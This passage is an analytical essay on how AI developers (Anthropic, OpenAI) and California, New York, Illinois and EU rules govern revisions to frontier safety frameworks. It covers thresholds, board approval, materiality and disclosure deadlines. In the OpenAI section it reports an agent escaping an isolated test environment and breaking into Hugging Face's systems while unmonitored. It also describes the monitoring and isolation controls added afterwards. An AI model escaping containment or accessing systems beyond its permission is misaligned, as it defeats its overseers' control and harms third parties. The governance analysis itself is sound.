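The first item in that release mattered most. Anthropic considers the AI research threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold crossed if AI progress reaches double its normal rate, automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

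In Anthropic's example of doubling, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. A year at double the rate would bring two years' worth of progress, or 9 × 9 = 81.

The July revision settled whether progress crosses the threshold if it is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic decided that it does not, arguing that the trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. This reasoning is coherent, but AI would already be doing much of the research in such a case, and progress could speed up suddenly once whatever was holding it back went away.

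Other duties depend on this definition. Anthropic must obtain an external review when a Risk Report covers a model beyond this threshold and has significant redactions. Its promise to delay development when it is clearly ahead of competitors also applies only to models at this level. Narrowing the definition can therefore postpone both.

The evidence on timing is mixed. In November, a week after the narrower definition took effect, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its expectations of future models and its overall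 rate of progress. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold by itself.

The test in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was whether "a model could" compress two years of progress into one. The July wording instead covers progress that Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]". It is narrower in that steady progress does not count, but broader in that Anthropic may count a doubling it only expects. Anthropic based its November announcement on such an expectation.

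Version 3.3 made a similar mixed change to the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support, and it now requires a model to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The revision also lowered the level of damage from far beyond that of COVID-19 to comparable or worse. According to the changelog, these changes were meant to track the danger better. Under the rule that a mixed change counts as a weakening, both threshold revisions would get a "yes" on the first screening question.

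### What "minor" covered

Every revision at Anthropic goes to the board, so calling one "minor" has no effect on procedure. The labels are therefore useful evidence of how the company classifies its own changes, because it had no procedural reason to prefer one label over another. If Anthropic had a lighter tier for minor changes, three of the revisions in the table would presumably have gone there.

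Version 2.2 narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which are numbered sets of safeguards. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable staff working for a foreign government. The revision amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic made this change in the same month that it first put ASL-3 into practice.

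Anthropic gave two reasons. For biological weapons, it feared large numbers of people using an unfiltered model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. For automated AI research, it mainly feared sabotage by the AI itself, which requires no theft. However, a single thief who publishes the model's files would permanently give everyone an unfiltered model, which weakens the first reason. The company may still be right that this is unlikely, but a judgement about how likely a catastrophe is should go to somebody who can check it, even if the change is only a footnote.

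Version 3.1 is harder to classify. Version 3.0 described AI that could compress two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the pace of progress, which is harder to double because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. The choice therefore raised the threshold for anyone who had read it as researcher productivity.

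Anthropic said it had meant the harder reading all along, and its older policy supports this. The corresponding threshold in that policy referred to the rate of "effective scaling", which measures progress rather than staff output. However, Anthropic wrote on its website that neither of the two updates significantly changed the substance, but wrote in the changelog that the new definition involved "some substantive changes".

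The same thing happened with version 2.1. On its website, Anthropic mentioned a new general promise to reconsider all thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. It left out that this replaced a more specific promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. Anthropic disclosed the replacement in the changelog and explained that thresholds do not fall neatly into levels.

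The website also offers marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. Rewrites are hard to mark up, but they are also the changes readers most need help following. Since August 2026, readers have also been able to consult a section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on what changed in the policy since the previous report.

### Detail that leaves the document

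If every change to a safety framework needs the board's approval, staff have a reason to leave out things that change often. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, is a clear example. Earlier versions relied on tests specified in advance, while version 2.0 asked for a reasoned case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that its best tests changed so often that this approach was "more practical" than having the board approve the tests beforehand.

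Another reason was that fixed tests can miss new dangers, or give a false alarm when a model is still far from the real threshold. The old arrangement had also caused trouble. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that staff had replaced the placeholder tests for autonomous abilities with ones they considered stronger, although one reading of the policy required a formal revision first. Anthropic changed the policy to resolve the ambiguity.

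Version 2.0 also dropped the rule that testers should use 1 percent of a model's training computation to draw out its abilities, and a sixfold safety buffer between tested models and dangerous ones. It replaced detailed ASL-3 measures with descriptions of the results they should achieve. The new wording may have produced better tests and safeguards, but an outsider can check a figure of 1 percent much more easily than a "reasoned case".

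Version 3.0 went further by moving much of the content into the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which contains the company's goals for improving its safeguards, and Risk Reports, which describe the safeguards in use. The board receives both but does not normally have to approve either. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve Risk Reports. If a safeguard later differs from its description, Anthropic must either bring it back in line or report the difference, generally in the next Risk Report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk.

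In practice, Anthropic has more than one tier. The board must approve a change to the policy's text in advance, while many changes to what the company does need only an entry in a periodic report. This division may be sensible, since it spares directors from voting on every update to a filter. But the company arrived at it by moving material between documents, and no rule specifies which kinds of commitment must stay in the policy.

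Anthropic does keep a good public record of changes to its Roadmap. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and target date of each goal the company has completed or substantially altered. It shows, for example, that Anthropic aimed by January 2027 to build an internal system for finding ways past its filters, finished in October 2026 and then removed the goal. A similar archive of deleted policy clauses would help readers more than a summary does.

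Some new commitments also start outside the policy. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described voluntary measures that the company hopes "to formalize over time". One is a 14-day wait before new models may help to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The policy's clause on revisions does not cover such a measure while it is only in an essay.

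A change plan like those drug regulators approve would avoid part of this problem. The board would approve only the conditions for replacing a test, and those conditions would stay in the policy when the tests changed.

### Interpreting the policy without revising it

The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Someone has to do this, because questions come up that the drafters did not foresee. But an interpretation can have the same effect as a revision. If the officer decides that a threshold does not cover a certain way of using a model, the safeguard no longer applies to that use, and the decision need not go to the board or appear in the changelog.

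In July 2026, after the question of how to treat steady progress with heavy AI assistance came up in discussion, Anthropic put its answer in the policy text, where outsiders could read and criticise it. It had not done this for the replacement tests in 2024, and disclosed that months later. The policy does not determine which course the officer should take.

American stock exchanges must file an interpretation with their regulator if the existing rule does not reasonably imply it. Anthropic has some internal checks instead. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and at least one board member can receive reports about the officer. The board gets quarterly updates on such reports. About once a year an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but it does not review the substance of decisions. Employees also cannot object to an interpretation they do not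 know about. A dated public list of the officer's interpretations, with sensitive details removed, would let staff and outsiders see when a rule's meaning had shifted.

### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

The hardest test of the procedure came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had called itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 dropped that language. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, describe several other losses:

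- Anthropic no longer specifies safeguards for two levels beyond its current models, only for the next one.
- Security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model's files is now a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to meet alone.
- The threshold for AI that can do the work of an entry-level researcher is gone, and so is the duty to show at that point that the company has reduced the risks to an acceptable level.
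- Radiological and nuclear dangers are no longer on the list.

The safeguards already in use stayed in place. To offset the losses, Anthropic added the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, which also cover some models it uses only internally.

Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold just as it was becoming hard to deny that its models had reached it. Two weeks earlier, the company had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, which covered some of the same ground as the missing duty.

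Anthropic argued that a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful ones. It said its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model was dangerous, which made it hard to persuade governments or rivals to act. It added that governments had moved slowly and that one security standard at the top of the scale was, according to the research organisation RAND, "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but this would have defeated their purpose. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, telling Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

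Williams and Freund add another argument for the change. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold would have brought heavy burdens or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to admit crossing one. Their view of the change went from rather negative to more positive because they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that the change makes the release of unacceptably risky models more likely, that other developers will loosen their policies without adopting the new reports, and that Anthropic largely evaluates its own work.

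According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, many close observers believe that Anthropic broke its commitments, and some now consider such promises worthless. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy's influence on regulation had never depended on the commitments being "ironclad". His readers argued over whether earlier writing on such policies had implied a pause even if rivals carried on. Before the rewrite, a commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* had complained that the policy never strictly required a pause and was presented misleadingly.

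The dispute is partly about an escape clause. In 2023 it allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024, Williams and Freund note, the company widened it to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This made every later commitment conditional, yet the change is missing from the "most notable changes" in the changelog entry for version 2.0. A board had to approve that revision too, so prior approval did not ensure that the public heard about a major loosening.

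Board approval meant that no executive acting alone could drop the promise to pause, and that identifiable directors are answerable for the decision. The only input from people with nothing to lose from a pause was the Trust's advice. Anthropic's announcement does not give the views of the Trust or the directors. A futures exchange certifying a new rule would have had to describe any substantive objections from its own board that it had not acted on.

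The procedure also gave outsiders no time to comment, because Anthropic announced the new text on the day it took effect. Readers found the ambiguity in the AI research threshold after publication, and Anthropic took 37 days to issue a corrected version. If it had given a month's notice, it could have fixed the wording before anybody had to rely on it.

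## OpenAI: only material updates reach the board

OpenAI has two safety frameworks. The Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, is the company's own policy on the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, explains how OpenAI meets its obligations under Californian law and the EU's code of practice for AI. Anthropic sends every change to its board, but OpenAI promises to show its directors only "material" updates to the Frontier Governance Framework. It leaves changes to the Preparedness Framework to the chief executive.

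### How an update goes through

Section 7 of the Frontier Governance Framework lists the OpenAI staff who may propose an update: the Safety Advisory Group (a panel of OpenAI leaders that assesses the dangers of new models), the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. The legal department oversees the process with other staff and determines which updates the document needs. It must also assess the whole framework at least once every 12 months, considering factors such as new laws, more capable models and incidents elsewhere in the industry.

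OpenAI presents material updates "for oversight" to two groups of directors. One is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The other is the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for following the EU code. OpenAI also publishes the changes and its reasons in a changelog within 30 days of the update, the same deadline as in Californian law.

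In Section 7, OpenAI doesn't commit to telling the directors about any other update or listing it in the changelog. There may therefore be no public record of an update that OpenAI considers immaterial, and readers would have to keep old copies of the framework and compare them to find it.

A reorganisation can also change who may propose updates without any edit to the list. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but the company says the team remains. Whoever is right, the list would still name the Head of Preparedness even if that person had lost their staff. The independence condition in the American nuclear quality assurance rule would cover such a case.

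### Presenting and approving

The "Update and approval process" part of section 7 doesn't specify who approves updates. If OpenAI only presents an update to the directors, the new text can take effect even if they object. The framework also doesn't require OpenAI to present an update before it takes effect.

Directors who dislike an update can question the executives and press for a reversal. But by then the company may already have published the change and acted on it. Many directors who would refuse to approve a doubtful change would probably hesitate to overturn it after the fact.

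The framework does not define "material" or specify who decides whether an update is material. The legal department runs the process, so it probably decides. The general counsel, who normally heads that department, can also propose updates, so the same people could write a change and decide whether it is material.

A lawyer who worries about penalties under California law may label doubtful updates material to be safe, while another may see the label as an admission that the company has loosened its rules, and avoid it. OpenAI has less to gain from classifying a change as minor than a European railway company does, because a material update requires only a presentation and a published explanation. The railway companies' behaviour is therefore an imperfect guide to OpenAI's.

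Changes to some of the framework's risk tiers, its name for capability thresholds, are hard to classify. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in elections, as exploratory, and warns that the tier "may be substantially changed over time". Most of its tiers for loss of control carry a similar warning. If OpenAI later writes a very high threshold for manipulation, that threshold would determine when stronger protection begins, so the answer to the first screening question should be at least "cannot tell", even though OpenAI's lawyers could argue that readers already expected a change.

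OpenAI sets in advance the test scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, but the framework does not list them. The company can therefore change these scores without updating the framework, much as Anthropic can change its tests without a vote of its board.

Trivial changes are easy to classify. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' policies, recorded an update to the framework on 6 July in which a title line disappeared and the word "Loading…" appeared near the share button. On 10 September it recorded that the loading text had gone and the page title had a new separator. The answer to all five screening questions is plainly no for these changes, and there is no reason to take them to a board.

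These records are unreliable evidence of changes to the framework itself, though. The tracker compares versions of the short web page on which OpenAI announced the framework, which is a separate 20-page file, so a new threshold in the file would not necessarily show up. The word "Loading…" also appears in copies of other OpenAI pages, so the tracker may have copied the page before it finished loading rather than recorded an edit by OpenAI. A complete changelog from OpenAI, with a line for every edit, however trivial, would be more reliable.

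### The Preparedness Framework has a different route

When OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The current version of the *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) has a separate procedure for changes.

| | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework |
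|---|---|---|
| Who reviews a change | Legal department, with other staff | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | Not stated | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates |
| Directors' role | Two groups of directors see material updates | The safety committee can review decisions, and the full board can reverse them |
| Publication of changes | Within 30 days, with reasons, if material | No deadline stated |
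| Regular review | At least once every 12 months | At least once a year |

The older document is clearer than the newer one about who decides, but less clear about what the public will see. The Preparedness Framework does not distinguish between large and small changes, so the chief executive can approve a rewrite the same way as a minor correction.

The Safety Advisory Group is a weak check on this decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. It can also decide without the group, which under the framework does not have the ability to "filibuster". The chief executive also makes the final decision on releasing models, so the same person can relax a standard and then decide that a new model meets it, unless the board intervenes.

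When OpenAI revised the framework this way in 2025, it published a change log with 12 entries. They disclose, for example, that OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework, downgraded nuclear and radiological risks to a research topic and gave less priority to safety drills. But the log covers only "key changes" and does not mention the dropped promise on outside research and government access.

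Because OpenAI has two documents, it can weaken a commitment in one without changing the other. The highest cybersecurity tier in the Frontier Governance Framework uses almost the same words as the "Critical" threshold in the Preparedness Framework. For a model at that level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework has no such halt, and only bars release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI could therefore delete the halt without changing the Frontier Governance Framework, which contains the 30-day publication promise.

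The two documents also define severe harm differently. The Frontier Governance Framework includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The Preparedness Framework requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A change that is material under one definition might not be under the other.

### When a competitor releases a riskier system

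The Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards without a revision. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability. ("High" is the threshold below "Critical".) It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also meet these conditions:

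- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

Suppose a rival releases a model that gives novices real help with biological weapons and has almost no filters. OpenAI could then loosen its own biology filters without changing the framework's text. A procedure that screens only revisions would miss this, even though the answer to the second screening question, whether a safeguard gets weaker, would be yes.

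There is a reasonable case for the clause. If anyone can get dangerous help from one model, strict filters on another may prevent little harm while blocking legitimate scientists. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. OpenAI must also acknowledge the change, which is more open than making an exception quietly.

But a second source of dangerous help can still matter, because a government might shut down the first, or a criminal might not know how to use it. The condition on overall risk is also hard to check, since OpenAI would have to measure how much it adds to a danger that someone else had already increased. Requiring more protection than a rival provides adds little safety if the rival provides almost none.

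Another passage allows a similar judgement with less publicity. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient for a release, it considers the risk from other companies' models and public evidence of how well those companies protect them. If rivals protect their models poorly, the group could therefore judge weaker safeguards sufficient without OpenAI formally adjusting its requirements. The framework does not specify when such a judgement counts as an adjustment that the company must acknowledge.

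The 2025 revision introduced the clause. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes it as one of the improvements, but its change log entry begins with the word "Clarify". An outside reviewer should treat any use of the clause as a revision and ask for the evidence about the rival before the safeguards change. The Frontier Governance Framework has no equivalent clause.

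### August 2026: the practice changed before the text

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

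A few weeks later OpenAI had a second reason to act, when it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had already paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on models intended for release. The company now required stronger isolation for programs that models write, and automated monitoring of Astra whenever it used tools. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a monitor's most serious kind of alert was false, they were expected to stop the activity.

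In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it "will evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring these safeguards together. It gave no date and did not name who would approve the new version. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already in progress.

The old text of the Preparedness Framework did not set out the safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached it and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The announcement's link to the framework still led to the April 2025 version.

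OpenAI set its strictest safeguards without revising the framework that calls for them. This did not necessarily breach the framework, because OpenAI had only "expected" to update it, and the rule on halting development does not require the company to specify the Critical safeguards in the framework itself. It is less clear whether the halt should have begun on 7 August. The Frontier Governance Framework says that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold when it could not rule this out. Under that approach, OpenAI could continue developing Astra only after specifying safeguards that met the Critical standard. It continued some work on Astra under its new controls, and may have considered them sufficient.

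OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December 2026, so it isn't clear who approved it or what it requires for later changes. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave guidelines for writing safety arguments before large training runs and added that the company was "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described further changes, including training its most advanced models without live internet access.

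Other recent statements describe new measures and proposals outside the Preparedness Framework. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, after the state sued on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach, a spokesman listed published reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying when agents depart from instructions. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026) reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the president, Greg Brockman, want companies to agree on shared capability limits and prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. They left open who would enforce the limits.

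Unless OpenAI changes the procedure first, the Safety Advisory Group will review the rewritten framework, the chief executive or a designee will approve it, and the board will be able to reverse that decision. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four outside organisations OpenAI let into its labs in November will study its models and safeguards, but mentions no role for them in approving the framework.

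### Should a tightening wait for approval?

A change that only tightens a framework should take effect at once, as a stronger warning on an American medicine can. If OpenAI had needed a regulator's consent to monitor Astra more closely, the model would have run with weaker monitoring while officials reviewed the request. Neither of OpenAI's frameworks prevented closer monitoring, and the company announced its first measures within a day of reaching its conclusion.

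Tightening can still have drawbacks worth reviewing afterwards. OpenAI's stricter rules also delayed safety research, and the company moved that work to the new environments first. Astra's extra checks may sometimes interrupt people finding and fixing security flaws. A reviewer could propose corrections to measures like these while they are in force.

A bigger problem is that the August measures appear only in blog posts. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it watches, so there will be pressure to cut it back. The company could do so without revising the Preparedness Framework, which never required this monitoring. The chief executive would not have to approve a new text, and readers comparing versions of the framework would see no difference.

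A rule could instead give developers a fixed period, such as 60 days, to either write a new safeguard into their framework or announce when the safeguard will end. Removing a safeguard from the framework would then count as a loosening and need the same approval as any other loosening. A developer could still try a burdensome measure for three months by announcing an end date. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had until 17 October to do one or the other for the measures it described on 18 August.

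## California, New York, Illinois and the EU: publication and notice instead of approval

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own procedures for revising their safety frameworks, and the law mostly leaves that choice to them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have rules that apply to these frameworks or soon will. None requires a developer to get anyone's approval before changing the text. The developer must publish the new version or send it to an official, and may do so after the change has taken effect.

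| Rules | Revisions covered | Who learns of them, and when | Reasons | If the developer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | "Material" ones | The public, within 30 days | A justification | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | "Material" ones | The public, within 30 days | A justification | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
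| Illinois, from January 2028 | "Material" ones | The public, within 30 days, and an auditor once a year | A justification | Same as New York |
| EU code of practice, for companies that signed it | Every update | The EU's AI Office, within five business days; the public may get a summary | A changelog explaining how and why | The European Commission can demand information and fine breaches of the underlying law |

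### California's 30 days

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies its framework rules to "large frontier developers". These are companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the security of model files.

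In California, a developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the modified framework and a justification on its own website within 30 days. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from models used inside the company, but developers do not have to send it the framework or any revision. They also don't have to mark additions and deletions, as futures exchanges must, or keep the old version online, so a reader who wants to compare the two versions needs a saved copy.

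The law does not specify what a justification must contain, so one sentence might be enough. But it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that removed a safeguard and called the edit a clarification could therefore face a penalty, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

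SB 53 does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out within days of the governor's signature. The omission is odd because developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide when a *model* has changed enough to need a new public report, but not how they decide when the *framework* has changed enough to need a justification. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to three definitions every year, but this term is not among them. A small amendment could require each developer to publish its own test for a material change, which would at least give the attorney general a standard for checking doubtful classifications.

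A developer must also review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It does not have to publish the result of the review, so if the text stays the same, outsiders cannot tell whether the review took place.

### A weakening, day by day

Suppose a developer's framework forbids releasing any model with strong biological abilities until outside testers have tried to defeat the model's filters. The developer decides to drop that requirement.

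- **Day 0:** The new text takes effect inside the company. The website still shows the old one.
- **Day 1:** The company releases a model that no outsider has tested. By then it must also publish a report on the model that summarises its risk assessments and states how far outside evaluators were involved.
- **Days 2 to 29:** People use the model. If the company has published the model's files, others copy them.
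- **Day 30:** The company publishes the new framework and its justification.
- **Day 31 onwards:** No official can suspend the change. The attorney general can sue if the publication was late, incomplete or misleading, but not because the change was unwise.

The report on day 1 could reveal the change, because a careful reader would notice that no outsider took part although the framework on the website requires it. The company could not safely reply that it had followed "our framework", since readers would take this to mean the published one. A cautious legal department would probably publish the revision before the release. This pressure applies only to revisions that affect a new model. A developer that cut back its monitoring of an existing model, or relaxed the security of its files, would have no report to publish at the time.

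It is also unclear whether the release on day 1 was lawful. Under SB 53, a developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and on day 1 the published framework still required outside testing. But the 30-day period seems to assume that a company can change its framework first and publish the change later, and that reading fits the wording better. Adding a sentence to the law that bars material modifications from taking effect before publication would settle the point. Anthropic already promises to publish changes to its policy on or before the day they take effect, so the burden cannot be very heavy.

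### What a developer risks by staying silent

If the company never publishes the change, only the attorney general can take it to court, for a penalty of up to $1 million depending on how serious the violation is. The law covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of any covered company's annual revenue. Paying the penalty does not restore the old text, and the law does not specify whether a year without publishing the change counts as one violation or many.

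Staff are the most likely to reveal an unannounced change. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, and the state's general whistleblower law still protects other staff. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

Developers can face the same penalty for failing to follow their own frameworks, which gives some legal force to procedures they adopted voluntarily. For example, OpenAI promises in its Frontier Governance Framework to present material updates to two groups of directors. If it skipped that step, the attorney general could sue. A developer could go further by requiring an outside auditor to approve any weakening of its framework. It would then need the auditor's approval even for a revision that removed the auditor's role.

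Fining companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less. SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection. A developer must describe its approach to each of ten subjects, so it cannot drop outside testing from the document, but saying that it uses outside testers where it sees fit would probably be enough. A company that replaces a firm commitment with a vague one reduces its legal risk, and the law requires it only to publish the change and a reason for it.

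California's best-known enforcement action so far, its 16 November suit over the Hugging Face breach, concerns conduct rather than the wording of a framework. The state asked the court to order changes at OpenAI. SB 53 provides only for money penalties in such cases, so such an order would probably have to rest on another law. The order would also be harder to escape than a framework, because OpenAI could not change it by issuing a new version.

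### New York: the same rule, with a regulator attached

New York's governor signed a first version of the state's law in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended version follows California's closely. The rule on revisions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is almost word for word the same as California's and also leaves "material" undefined. Unlike California, New York requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", which could make it somewhat harder to replace a specific commitment with a vague one.

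The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The first version had maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million.

The main difference is that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and charge developers for the cost. Developers must report a serious safety incident to this office within 72 hours, but they don't have to tell it about a revision, so its staff would have to watch the companies' websites for changes.

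New York's office may be able to require notice of framework revisions without a new law. Large developers need a current disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in the state. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and developers must renew it whenever that information changes materially. The act lists only details such as ownership, addresses and contacts. If the office also required the current framework, developers would have to file again after each material revision. A court might find that this stretches a provision meant for registration. Even if it worked, the office would receive notice of revisions but could not veto them.

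### Illinois: an auditor who checks compliance

Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of these developers when its governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires audits. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes on the bill of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

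The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the 30-day rule for material modifications. Developers must register from January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit start only in January 2028. The auditor must understand the safety of advanced models, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the result. The developer must also give the auditor unredacted versions of what it has published. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

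The auditor examines compliance with the act's section on frameworks, so the audit covers whether the developer followed its framework and published material changes on time with a justification, but not whether a change was wise. Suppose a developer raises its threshold for biological weapons on 1 March 2028 and publishes the new text with three paragraphs of reasons on 20 March. The auditor can report full compliance even if the reasons are poor, and will measure the developer against the higher threshold for the rest of the year.

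If the developer instead files the same change as editorial and publishes no justification, the auditor has to decide whether the change was material to determine whether the company broke the 30-day rule. The auditor therefore checks the company's classification as well as its compliance. Unlike a European railway company, an Illinois developer also cannot save money by calling a change minor, because it pays for an audit every year.

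The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough power to carry out the rules. The auditor might then notice that a revision moved a decision from an independent committee to a manager, a change many compliance checks would miss.

The audit comes late, and the act sets no deadline for the auditor's report. If a developer weakened its framework in January 2028, hired the auditor that December and received the report in March 2029, the public could first read the findings in April 2029, 15 months after the change. An auditor who thinks a revision was misfiled can recommend better procedures but cannot restore the old text.

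Another provision could weaken the Illinois rule. California and New York let a developer comply with an equivalent federal law instead of the state's incident-reporting rules. In Illinois, complying with a federal law that the state has designated can count as complying with the whole act. The federal law must have comparable rules on incident reports and audits and must address catastrophic risk in a similar way, but it needs no specific rule on revisions. A developer could argue that such a law released it from the 30-day duty. The state could reply that the exemption applies only "to the extent that" the federal law covers the same ground.

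### The EU: every update, but mainly to an official

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act places duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the act.

The code's safety and security chapter has no materiality test for revisions, so a signatory cannot misclassify an edit as minor. For any update to its framework, it must write a changelog entry that describes how and why the text changed, with a version number and date. It must then give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, access to the updated framework within five business days of confirming the update. The deadline runs from the company's own decision, so the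 new text can already be in use when the AI Office first sees it.

Signatories must also reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to believe it is no longer adequate or they are no longer following it. Such reasons include a serious incident, safeguards that have become less effective, and a major change in how the company develops its models. The reassessment covers both the text and whether staff are following it, so a company that has stopped running a test should discover this before it edits the framework to match.

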